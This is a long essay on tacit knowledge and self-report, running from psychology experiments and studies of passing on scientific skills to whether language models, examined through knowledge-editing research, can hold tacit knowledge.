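For ratings of intelligence, the readers' estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For how much they liked the applicant, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and for sympathy and flexibility it was only slightly above zero. The outsiders were again about as accurate as the readers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than what an outsider could have guessed. This standard is just as useful for judging a language model's explanations of itself.

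The standard is better than some of the evidence. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant data found signs that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. Group averages can also hide individuals who know what swayed them. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Their results show that confident reports can be badly mistaken, but not how often this happens in ordinary life.

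### Defending a choice one did not make

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) remarked that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but that nobody was continuing its experiments. Their own method, which they call choice blindness, can show that a particular person has given a false reason. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen, and asked the participant to explain the choice.

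Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The figure was at most 26% when it included those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Swaps between quite different faces were no easier to spot than swaps between similar ones, but people noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had seen the swap but been afraid to mention it. The same group later repeated the trick with jam and tea, and tasters noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

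Independent raters found the explanations for swapped photographs as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices, so the way an explanation of a real choice sounds is no reason to trust it more. Some people gave reasons that fitted only the face in their hand, like praising dark hair after choosing a blonde. These are clearly confabulated, since dark hair cannot be why someone chose a blonde. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, as when someone praised a smile although the woman in the photograph they now held was not smiling. Many were too general to assign to either face. The explanations of swapped photographs therefore can't all be counted as invented.

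### What people can report as they work

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defended verbal reports with a model of how people produce them. In the model, a person can attend to only a few items at once, perhaps four, and can report those directly. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can say "315" on working out 7 × 45 and "765" at the end. They cannot say how they remembered that 7 × 5 is 35, because no intermediate step of that recall passes through attention. As people practise a task, more of its steps happen without attention, which is one reason experts leave steps out when they explain their work.

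If the model is right, people should be able to say aloud what they are attending to without disturbing their thinking much. In a study by D. A. Karpf, 40 people who thought aloud while learning to tell letter patterns apart solved as many problems as 20 people who worked in silence, though they took about 50% longer. Asking people for their reasons, however, can change the thinking it is meant to reveal. When Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith made people give a reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, those people solved it in fewer moves.

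Ericsson and Simon thought that Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked questions that people could not answer from memory. Being asked "Why do you suppose you did that?" encourages people to theorize. To say what difference a passage made, a reader would have to compare people who read it with people who didn't, having been in only one of those groups. Many of the questions also came too late, when people could no longer recall what they had been attending to.

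The two sides interpret one experiment differently. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set a cord swinging. Within a minute, most tied a weight to a cord and swung it as a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Nisbett and Wilson stress that people who had first seen a useless hint credited that hint instead. Ericsson and Simon stress that everyone who described reaching the solution in several steps mentioned the swinging cord, and that those who didn't mention it said the idea had come all at once. Both findings fit the view that people report what they attended to and guess the rest.

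The weakness of Ericsson and Simon's account is that it can be hard to refute, because a defender can always say that people never attended to whatever they fail to report. The account needs separate evidence of what people attended to, and the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed provide little of it. Ericsson and Simon also accept that even careful reports leave things out, so a report that is good evidence for what it contains can still be poor evidence that nothing else was going on.

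### Which knowledge resists report?

The best case for unreportable knowledge comes from quick recognition and practised skill. Nisbett and Wilson note that people asked for their mother's maiden name can only say that it "just came" to them, as Ericsson and Simon's model predicts. Some evidence also shows that knowledge becomes harder to report as practice makes it easier to use. In a 1966 study by Sanford Dean and Robert Martin, many people who learned pairs of items reported using a linking item from an earlier list. A group that practised for ten more rounds reported such links less often. People could name the links before the extra practice, so the questions were not at fault.

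In 1935, H. J. Rees and H. E. Israel ran an experiment similar to the grammar studies but with a much simpler rule. They gave people a long series of anagrams with the letters always scrambled in the same order. When an anagram had more than one solution, people chose the one that fitted the usual order, but did not report noticing any order. They did notice when the scramble was more complicated. People seem able to use a simple regularity without being able to report it, at least when the task goes quickly. It is much less certain that they can unconsciously learn something as elaborate as a grammar, since knowledge of letter pairs explains most of what Reber's participants could do.

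The position of the stockings influenced Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, but it would be strange to say that they *knew* the right-hand pair was better because of where it lay. As with Henry's patient and the antibodies, the position affected them without being knowledge they held. Experiments like this one and the swapped photographs are strong evidence against taking people's explanations of themselves on trust, but only indirect evidence about skills that people have and cannot describe.

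We can learn little from these experiments about collective tacit knowledge. Their participants mostly learned or chose alone, in a single session, and the experimenter had decided in advance what counted as correct. When someone judges whether a remark is rude, no correct answer has been set in advance, and an experimenter who wanted to test their report would first have to find out what they had based the judgment on.

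## How has tacit knowledge been passed on and drawn out of experts?

Laboratories, hospitals and hatcheries rely on skills that take months or years to learn, so people there have a practical reason to pass them on, whereas what people learned in the psychologists' experiments was of no use afterwards. The oldest way to pass on a skill is for a newcomer to work beside someone who has it. More recently, interviewers have asked experts to describe what they do, and outsiders have tried to work it out by watching them.

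### Building a laser from written instructions

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. At high pressure, the current that powers a gas laser tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form and sent them across the laser's axis instead of along it. The equipment cost £2,000 at most, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

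In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the technique for building the laser reached Britain. He found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, interviewed their members, and later visited the five North American laboratories involved. He could easily tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge by whether its laser worked.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had each learned from another that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between them. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

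Visitors often failed at first too, since even the people with working lasers did not fully understand them. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins later explained one common mistake. The lead from a large capacitor to the top electrode has to be short, because a long lead has too much inductance and so resists rapid changes in current. A circuit diagram shows what connects to what but not how far apart things are, so people who had only the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers produced no beam. Those who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

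Written information could also make the laser seem harder to build than it was. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group found such precise machining impossible. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that talking to each other could have saved about six months and £2,000.

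The British groups saw one another as competitors. A common tactic was to answer visitors' questions truthfully but volunteer nothing, which works when visitors don't know what to ask. The early articles were meant mainly to establish who had built the laser first, so their failure as instructions is weak evidence that good instructions were impossible. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. One American laboratory set out to build a laser from it, but first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances.

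Much of the missing knowledge was easy to state once someone had noticed it, for example, that the lead should be short. Collins later called this kind of knowledge relational. People needed personal contact because neither side knew beforehand what was worth saying.

### Measuring how long sapphire rings

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, studied a measurement that was harder to copy. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal indicates how slowly its vibrations die away. If the crystal vibrates at frequency *f*, and the vibration takes a time *τ* to shrink to about 37% of its starting size, then

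*Q* = *πfτ*.

Physicists wanted a material with a high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, because it would add less noise. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but none got much above 5 × 10⁷ until the summer of 1999. In a crystal that vibrates 40,000 times a second, a Q of 4 × 10⁸ corresponds to a decay time *τ* of about 53 minutes, and a Q of 5 × 10⁷ to less than 7 minutes.

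To measure Q, experimenters hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing and use a laser to track how the ringing fades. Energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the reading too low, and very few mistakes make it too high, so Western physicists had a reason to take the Russian figures seriously. But they could not rule out that the Russians simply had better crystals.

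Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of suspending it without getting above about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this crystal was not as good as he had said. They still believed him, because they had seen how carefully he worked. In June 1999, at the end of another week with Checkhov, they measured a Q of over 10⁸. They got a similar result with sapphire grown in America, so the high Q did not depend on Russian crystals. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

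Checkhov hung his crystals on very short lengths of fine silk, while the Glasgow group had used longer suspensions and steel wire. He pumped out air for half as long before trial runs, which don't need the best vacuum, so he had time for more of them. The Glasgow group used to accept a value if they got it several times in a morning, but Checkhov would continue for days, making tiny changes.

Checkhov also greased the thread. A book by Braginsky's group recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, but the group had no way to specify the right amount. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. Sometimes Checkhov just ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group found that this worked only with some people's skin and began recording in their notebooks whose grease they had used.

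Collins gives five reasons why knowledge like this may fail to reach someone who has only read about an experiment:

- The people who have it keep it to themselves, or a journal has no room for it.
- The two sides pay attention to different things, so one doesn't mention what the other doesn't think to ask about.
- Someone can convey it by pointing, demonstrating or letting another person feel it, but not in words or pictures.
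- Nobody has realised that it matters, although a visitor may pick it up as a habit.
- People have the ability without knowing how they do it, as when they speak their native language grammatically, and others can acquire it only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation.

The length of the thread and the quality of the vacuum come under the first two reasons, and the grease comes under the second, third and fourth. Collins thinks the fifth played no major part, because both groups already shared the same broad scientific language. He suggests that experimenters could help each other by publishing how many attempts a measurement took at first and how many it still takes. Without that information, others might give up too soon, just as someone who thought cycling took a minute to learn would give up after a few falls and conclude that bicycles can't be ridden.

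Neither of Collins's studies had a comparison group, so the Glasgow physicists might have succeeded without Checkhov with another year of work. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently matched the Russian results, using tungsten wire. Visits may therefore not have been the only way to get the result.

Blaming failure on missing knowledge also assumes that there was a real result to reproduce. Collins is known for arguing that scientists in a dispute may have to agree on the right answer before they can tell whether a failed replication was done badly. Pinch (2013) sees a tension between that argument and the realism behind Collins's notion of tacit knowledge. The tension matters little for the laser, which plainly worked. But with the sapphire, nobody in Glasgow could be sure before June 1999 that there was anything to learn.

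Knowledge that passes only between people can disappear with them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if weapons design stopped and no new designers learned from the old ones, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they point out that Soviet designers had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original had taken. This was partly because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. They also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

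### Interviewing experts

In the 1980s, many companies wanted to put specialists' knowledge into expert systems, programs that applied if–then rules to problems such as diagnosing a disease or a faulty machine. Getting the rules out of the specialists became known as the knowledge-acquisition problem. Unlike an apprentice, who can fill gaps in instructions by watching, asking and guessing, an expert system had only its rules, so it failed wherever a specialist had left something out. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) describes two persistent weaknesses of this method. It depends on experts' ability to put their reasoning into words, and organising their answers takes people a great deal of work.

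Researchers developed better ways to question experts. In the critical decision method, the interviewer asks an expert to recall one difficult incident, then goes back through it, asking what the expert noticed at each point, what else they considered and what a beginner might have missed. This fits Ericsson and Simon's advice to ask people what they attended to rather than make them theorize. According to *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, Crandall and colleagues used the method with expert nurses in neonatal intensive care.

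Cognitive task analysis is the broader name for methods that try to capture the thinking behind a task as well as the visible actions. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, used it to measure how much surgeons leave out when they teach. They filmed three colorectal surgeons, all known as outstanding teachers, showing trainees how to do a colonoscopy. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and afterwards let them add anything they had missed. An interviewer then went through the recordings with the surgeons, asking about each decision, and used the answers to draw up lists of 26 steps and 16 decisions.

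While teaching, the surgeons mentioned 46% to 61% of the steps but explained how to carry out only 26% to 50%. They described 25% to 43% of the decisions. Sullivan and colleagues, like Ericsson and Simon, attributed such gaps to practice, which makes steps automatic.

That may be true of some steps, but the list also includes obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works. A surgeon is unlikely to have lost conscious access to those and may have thought them too obvious to mention. But a listed item can still leave most of the skill unexplained. For example, one of the decisions is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. A trainee who reads this learns to consider the force, but not how much would cause harm.

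Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that their measurement also has a weakness. No agreed list of steps existed, so they built one from interviews with the same three surgeons, using only one analyst. A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), included three additional surgeons in drawing up the standard. The procedure was a cricothyrotomy, which opens a blocked airway through the front of the neck. The three surgeons who taught it left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions on average. In interviews, they described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% when the interviewer used the techniques of cognitive task analysis. Even then, the average expert left out a third of what others could supply. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* compared cognitive task analysis with unaided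 recall for inserting a shunt in the femoral artery, and found that cognitive task analysis produced descriptions about 70% more complete.

Experts outside medicine leave out just as much. In *Experimental design and analysis strategies*, Feldon (2007) had researchers at different levels of expertise design studies and evaluate results. The researchers described their overall strategies clearly but omitted at least 48% of the steps they took. This is better evidence than the surgeons' lists in one respect, because it compares people's reports with what those same people did. In *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (Feldon, 2010), researchers' explanations were also largely inaccurate, and errors were more common when the work involved abstract thinking such as mental modelling. An interviewer who only collects more statements will therefore collect some false ones.

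Interviews can still be worth the effort. One meta-analysis found that people taught with material from cognitive task analysis did better by 0.87 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a teaching method. The main drawback is the time required. Sullivan and colleagues estimated that their analysis of a single procedure took about 30 hours.

### Finding the cue in chick sexing

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males on the day they hatch, a month before the birds look different from the outside. Professional chick sexers open the chick's vent, glance at a bump about the size of a pinhead, and decide which sex it is. They sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, notes that sexers often claim to have no idea how they do it, which has made them a favourite example of knowledge that nobody can put into words.

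For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) went to watch Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks in 50 years. Biederman had looked at a set of 18 published pictures, nine of each sex, on and off for almost two decades without seeing how to tell males from females. He and Shiffrar asked Carlson to circle the important part of each picture. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bump there was rounded outwards in males and flat or curved inwards in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of this.

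To test the cue, Biederman and Shiffrar showed the pictures to 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chick sexing. About half then spent around a minute reading a page of instructions, and everyone judged the pictures again in a new order. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% in the instructed group and fell from 59% to 54% in the other group. Five professional sexers scored 72% on the same pictures.

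After the instruction, the novices also made more of the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on individual pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This suggests that the novices had learned the cue the professionals used, rather than an unrelated one that also worked. Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle is unrelated to what riders use, and no child can ride by following it. Sexing a chick is easier to teach in words because a sentence can tell a person where to look and which of two shapes to look for.

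However, a minute of reading is not enough to train a chick sexer. The pictures came from articles about unusual types, and the professionals were used to live birds, whose bump they can press to see its shape better. Novices would also need to learn to hold the chick and open the vent without hurting it. The sexers said they needed two or three months to reach 95% accuracy, and several years to learn the rarest types, for which the simple rule may fail.

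The sexers could also describe more of what they did than their reputation suggests. They knew they were looking at the bump, and some called males "round" and females "pointy". But none remembered being shown a simple diagram in training. They had learned by sorting live chicks while an expert checked the results, so quite possibly nobody had needed to state the rule. Biederman and Shiffrar's contribution was to take what Carlson could point to and ask what all the males had in common, a question he had no reason to ask himself.

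### Letting a language model write the instructions

Biederman and Shiffrar needed an expert's help and careful observation to find the rules. Cho and colleagues tested whether a language model could find them in examples of experts' work, in this case mathematics tutoring. They had several hundred real conversations between tutors and primary-school pupils. Each conversation ended with a pupil's mistake and was paired with the reply a novice tutor gave and the reply an experienced teacher would have given. They gave 320 of these examples to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to write out the steps expert teachers use to decide what to say.

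For comparison, they used a three-step guide that other researchers had produced by cognitive task analysis with four expert tutors. They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, assigned each to one of five groups, and had them reply to five pupils' mistakes. The analysis covered 456 people. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring they were. The table shows how far the average of the two scores fell below that of the experienced teachers' replies.

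| Guide the novices received | Shortfall against experts, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| Steps GPT-4o drew from the conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| Three steps from interviews with expert tutors | 0.43 |
| Steps GPT-4o drew from the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

Novices with the last guide scored about as well as the experts, and a statistically significant 0.52 points higher than novices with the guide from the interviews. Cho and colleagues found that most of this advantage came from the caring score, where the difference was 0.82 points. The two guides did not differ significantly in how useful they made the replies.

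Cho and colleagues also had another company's model, Grok 4 Fast, score the replies, because a model might favour work based on its own instructions. The results were similar. Eight people with tutoring experience also rated a sample of replies. Their ratings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79) and less well on usefulness (0.54).

Cho and colleagues' results show that the layout of the advice mattered at least as much as whether it came from behaviour or from interviews. This is a more modest claim than their own conclusion, that GPT-4o put into words what the experts could not. GPT-4o's best guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and to end with encouragement. The interviewed experts had also mentioned encouragement, but their guide listed it as one of ten possible strategies, where a novice could easily miss it. When GPT-4o had to fit what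 it learned from the same conversations into three steps, its guide worked no better than the experts' own.

Cho and colleagues did not test whether experienced teachers actually make decisions using the steps that GPT-4o drew from expert conversations. They did compare those steps with general tips from a college's website for tutors, by having GPT-4o write replies to pupils using each. Replies based on the tips scored as well overall as those based on the steps. They scored higher on caring but 0.4 points lower on usefulness, so the conversations do seem to have contained something about teaching mathematics that the general advice left out.

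## Can a neural network have tacit knowledge?

The tutoring experiment left open whether experienced teachers use the steps that GPT-4o drew from their conversations. Their replies could fit those steps even if the teachers never followed them, just as a neural network's answers may fit a rule although nothing inside the network corresponds to it. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies set out conditions for saying that a network has tacit knowledge of a rule, and concluded that networks of the usual kind don't meet them. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), Céline Budding argues that language models can meet these conditions.

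### Two systems that give the same answers

For Davies, a system knows a rule explicitly if it contains a statement of the rule, like the if–then rules that an expert system looks up and applies. Tacit knowledge doesn't require such a statement, but it does require more than behaviour that happens to fit the rule. Budding gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. If every cat in the pictures has both pointed ears and slit pupils, the network's answers may fit a rule about either feature equally well, so they don't show which one it uses. W. V. Quine raised this problem in 1970 against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar. Many sets of rules fit what people say, so Quine asked what makes one of them the set that guides speakers.

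According to Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single state or mechanism inside it causes all the behaviour that the rule covers.

Suppose two programs answer 500 questions about which city a landmark is in, with 10 phrasings for each of 50 landmarks, and their answers are identical. The first is a lookup table with a separate row for every question. The second has a single component for each landmark, which produces the city for all 10 phrasings. If someone edits one row of the table so that an answer about the Eiffel Tower changes from Paris to Rome, the other nine phrasings still produce "Paris". If someone edits the Eiffel Tower component in the second program to make the same change, all 10 answers change, while the 490 answers about other landmarks stay the same. On Davies's account, only the second program has tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, even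 though asking the 500 questions could not distinguish the original programs.

Davies set three conditions. Semantic description requires the inputs and outputs to stand for something, as sentences about landmarks do. Causal systematicity, which the lookup table lacks, requires inputs with a shared pattern of meaning to reach their outputs through what Davies called a "causal common factor". Syntactic structure requires those inputs to share a physical property that triggers the common factor, and does not refer to grammar here. For example, all ten questions about the Eiffel Tower might switch on the same input unit in the program.

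Meeting these conditions shows that something inside the system guides its behaviour, but not whether the system can put it into words. A model that answers "Paris" has stated the fact, so its knowledge is tacit only in Davies's sense, whereas Polanyi's cyclist can't say how they balance.

### Does "coffee" look the same in every sentence?

Davies thought that networks lack syntactic structure. In most networks, a word corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. The pattern for "coffee" may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If inputs about coffee share no property, nothing ensures that they all trigger the same process, so the networks lack causal systematicity too. Awkwardly, this puts a network that can handle new phrasings in the same class as a lookup table, which can't.

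Budding accepts the other two conditions but relaxes this one. Inputs with similar meanings do not need to share an identical property, as long as the network represents them close together. In a transformer's embedding layer, which gives each word its first list of numbers, words with related meanings get similar lists. Budding argues that this closeness lets the network recognise related inputs and steers them towards the same processing.

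Budding may have conceded more to Davies than necessary. The first list of numbers that a transformer assigns to a token comes from a fixed table. Apart from any information about position, "coffee" therefore starts out identical in both phrases and takes on its context only in later layers. The relaxed condition matters for inputs that share no content words, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "that iron structure from the 1889 World's Fair". But closeness doesn't guarantee shared processing, because later layers may process two nearby points quite differently. Budding therefore also needs causal evidence from inside a model.

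### Editing the location of the Eiffel Tower

That evidence comes from experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, on early language models such as GPT-J. They disrupted a model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought it back. Certain modules in the middle layers mattered most. Meng and colleagues proposed that each module works like a key-value store, taking in a pattern for the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, as the key and producing a pattern for its properties, such as its location, as the value.

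They then rewrote individual facts with a method called rank-one model editing (ROME). In simplified form, a module with weights *W* turns a key *k* into the value *Wk*. To make the same key produce a new value *v*\*, the researchers replace *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ/(*k*ᵀ*k*).

The key *k* now gives exactly *v*\*. Any other key *q* receives a fraction of the change equal to (*k*ᵀ*q*)/(*k*ᵀ*k*), which measures how far *q* points in the same direction as *k*. If a paraphrase produces a key for which this fraction is 0.9, it gets 90% of the change, while a key at right angles to *k* gets none. (The full method adds a correction to protect other facts.)

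When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in another city, its answers to paraphrased questions usually gave the new location too, and most of its unrelated answers stayed the same. A model edited to place the tower in Berlin wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Davies's landmark program should behave the same way when someone changes a common factor. Budding calls these results compelling but preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge.

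The formula suggests a more cautious reading, because an edit will carry over to paraphrases that produce similar keys whether or not the module held the original fact. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits worked about as well elsewhere as in the places where Meng and colleagues' tracing had located the fact. Budding acknowledges this and suggests that a common factor may extend over several layers.

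Later work casts more doubt on the edits. *SAKE* (2025) reviews findings that edited models often fail to draw the logical consequences of a new fact, and that users can easily get them to express doubt about it and return to the old one in conversation. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) calls this superficial editing. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edits with negated questions. If a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also completes "The Eiffel Tower is not in" with "Rome", the edit has probably associated the two names without changing what the model takes to be true. The study concludes that most of editing's apparent success comes from such shortcuts.

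*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that the original facts survive editing. It reports that ROME and a related method interfere with the model's recall of a fact but leave the fact in place. A single mask that blocks a small part of the edited model's processing undid over 80% of the edits used to develop it and 70% of other edits. The edits therefore probably don't change the common factor that Budding had in mind. They may still show that different phrasings share some of the processing that leads to the answer, since a single edit affects many of them.

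Failures to draw consequences damage Budding's argument less than they seem to, because Davies's condition is always relative to a pattern. A model might use one mechanism to answer every question about where the Eiffel Tower is and another to answer which currency a visitor would need. It would then tacitly know the tower's location in Davies's sense, but its knowledge would be much more limited than that of someone who had understood that the tower was in Rome.

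The character count that Gurnee and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a better candidate for tacit knowledge than the edited facts. Their edits used states the model already had instead of writing a new association into its weights, and the effects were largely confined to line breaks. The model also wraps text without stating the count, whereas the location of the Eiffel Tower appears in the answer.

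### Is it knowledge, and could anyone describe it?

Some philosophers would not call any of this knowledge. To know that Paris is the capital of France, a person needs some idea of what France and a capital are, but speakers may follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts to state it. Gareth Evans argued that the state behind such a rule also differs from a belief in how people can use it. A belief that a mushroom is poisonous can affect what someone eats, says or gives to an enemy, while the state behind a rule of grammar mainly helps the speaker form and understand sentences. Budding mentions these objections but sets them aside, and keeps the term "tacit knowledge" for states that explain behaviour causally.

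The objection has some force, because Davies's conditions are easy to meet. A thermostat comes close to meeting them, since one metal strip accounts for all its responses to temperature. The objection is weaker against language models, which use "France" and "capital" in many different contexts. Whether this amounts to having concepts is a separate, disputed question, but researchers can investigate what causes a model's behaviour without settling it.

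Budding also distinguishes two kinds of hidden rule. The first is hard to find but can be described. For example, a network may have learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. Researchers can't simply read this rule off the weights, but with the right tools they could locate the mechanism and describe it. The second kind would guide behaviour but could not be described, even in principle. Budding adds that whether a rule can be described depends partly on the available vocabulary, since technical terms may describe a structure that ordinary words don't fit.

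The bump that chick sexers look at was hidden only in that it took work to find. The same is true of the character count, though describing how the model stores it takes some geometry. Showing that a rule can never be described would be very hard, because researchers who fail to describe it may only lack the right tools or terms. A rule may also remain tacit for the model even if researchers can state it.

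### Knowledge that the right question would bring out

Davies's test concerns what causes behaviour, whereas Collins classified tacit knowledge by why it goes unspoken. His category of relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but don't, applies most easily to models. Claude's knowledge that the next word had to be an adjective is an example, since asking a different question was enough to elicit it. Someone questioning a model can also try many wordings, without the model remembering earlier attempts, while the British scientists who visited laser laboratories had only one chance to ask a busy rival.

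Models can also lack relational knowledge that people have, and Collins and Thorne use the TEA laser again to explain why. Some people who copied the short lead from a working laser may have done so without thinking about inductance. The explanation for the short lead spread in conversation before it appeared in print. A language model trained only on the early articles would have had no more reason to keep the lead short than their readers did. Models can learn the explanation once someone writes it down, but by then laboratories will have new habits that nobody has described.

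### A skill without a body

Somatic tacit knowledge fits models worst. Collins attributed cyclists' inability to explain how they balance to the limits of human bodies, and a language model has no muscles to coordinate and no bicycle to keep upright while it computes. Tracking the character count of a line does resemble balancing on a bicycle in some ways. Both skills come from long practice and work without a spoken commentary, and an outsider can partly describe both. However, a model can also count slowly, such as by writing out the characters of a line and numbering them one at a time. The written count may then be correct without describing how the model tracks the length when it wraps text.

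A model's skills also spread differently from a cyclist's. Each cyclist has to learn to balance from scratch, but anyone who copies a model's weights gets the whole skill at once, without practice or a teacher. The fear that the skill of designing weapons could be lost when the last designers retire has no close parallel for a model as long as somebody keeps a copy of the weights.

The worst problem is that the category "somatic" no longer separates anything when applied to a model. In a person, it usefully distinguishes knowledge held in trained nerves and muscles from, say, a memorised address. In a model, the location of the Eiffel Tower and the ability to wrap text both lie in the weights, so if "somatic" means held in the workings of the system, everything a model learned in training is somatic. The comparison is still useful in a narrower sense, because some of a model's processing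 may be inaccessible to whatever produces its reports, as the muscular twitch was to Polanyi's subjects. Researchers have to establish that case by case and cannot infer it from the model's lack of a body.

Models can also be the reverse of the cyclist, able to explain in great detail how to ride because they have read what many riders and engineers wrote, but never having ridden. In this respect they are more like Ryle's chess player, who knew all the maxims, than like a cyclist with a hidden skill.

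### Can a model learn what a closed group knows?

The main argument that models lack collective tacit knowledge comes from Collins. In a study published in 2014, he sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. Its author was a physics professor, and one of the physicists remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The physicists still decided not to pursue it. Their reasons included never having heard of the author or the journal, the author's thin record, a small circle of people citing one another, and a style typical of attacks on relativity.

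Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking within small groups of experts who trust one another. Language models learn from text and don't take part in those conversations. They might reach similar verdicts from patterns in the literature, but a filter that rejected whatever looked unusual would also reject every radical discovery. Physicists make exceptions, as when they took seriously Joe Weber's surprising claim about the sensitivity of one type of detector, partly because he had earned their respect.

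This is a good account of how the physicists acquired their judgement, but it doesn't show that a model couldn't match it. Several of the reasons they gave rest on facts that a model with access to the literature can look up, such as a journal's standing, an author's earlier work and who cites whom. Collins and Thorne reply that somebody would still have to decide how much self-citation is too much. That is fair, but a model could learn to weigh such signs from examples, as a student does. They gave the paper to physicists but not to models, so their study offers no direct comparison.

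Collins and Thorne compared models with people using a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the standard game, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one holding a car and the other two holding goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to show a goat and offers a switch. The first choice has a 1/3 chance of being right, so switching wins the car with probability 2/3. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne asked 20 models whether a contestant should switch if the game took place after the apocalypse. All 20 advised switching. Ten people who answered the same question all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

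The contrast is striking but less clear-cut than it sounds. Collins and Thorne left out four of their 14 human replies, two that gave no reasons and two that disputed the original solution. Discarding the bare "yes" and "no" made it more likely that everyone remaining would mention the goat. The puzzle also leaves open which prize the contestant wants, so the usual answer is more unimaginative than wrong. Some people who thought of the goat got the probabilities wrong.

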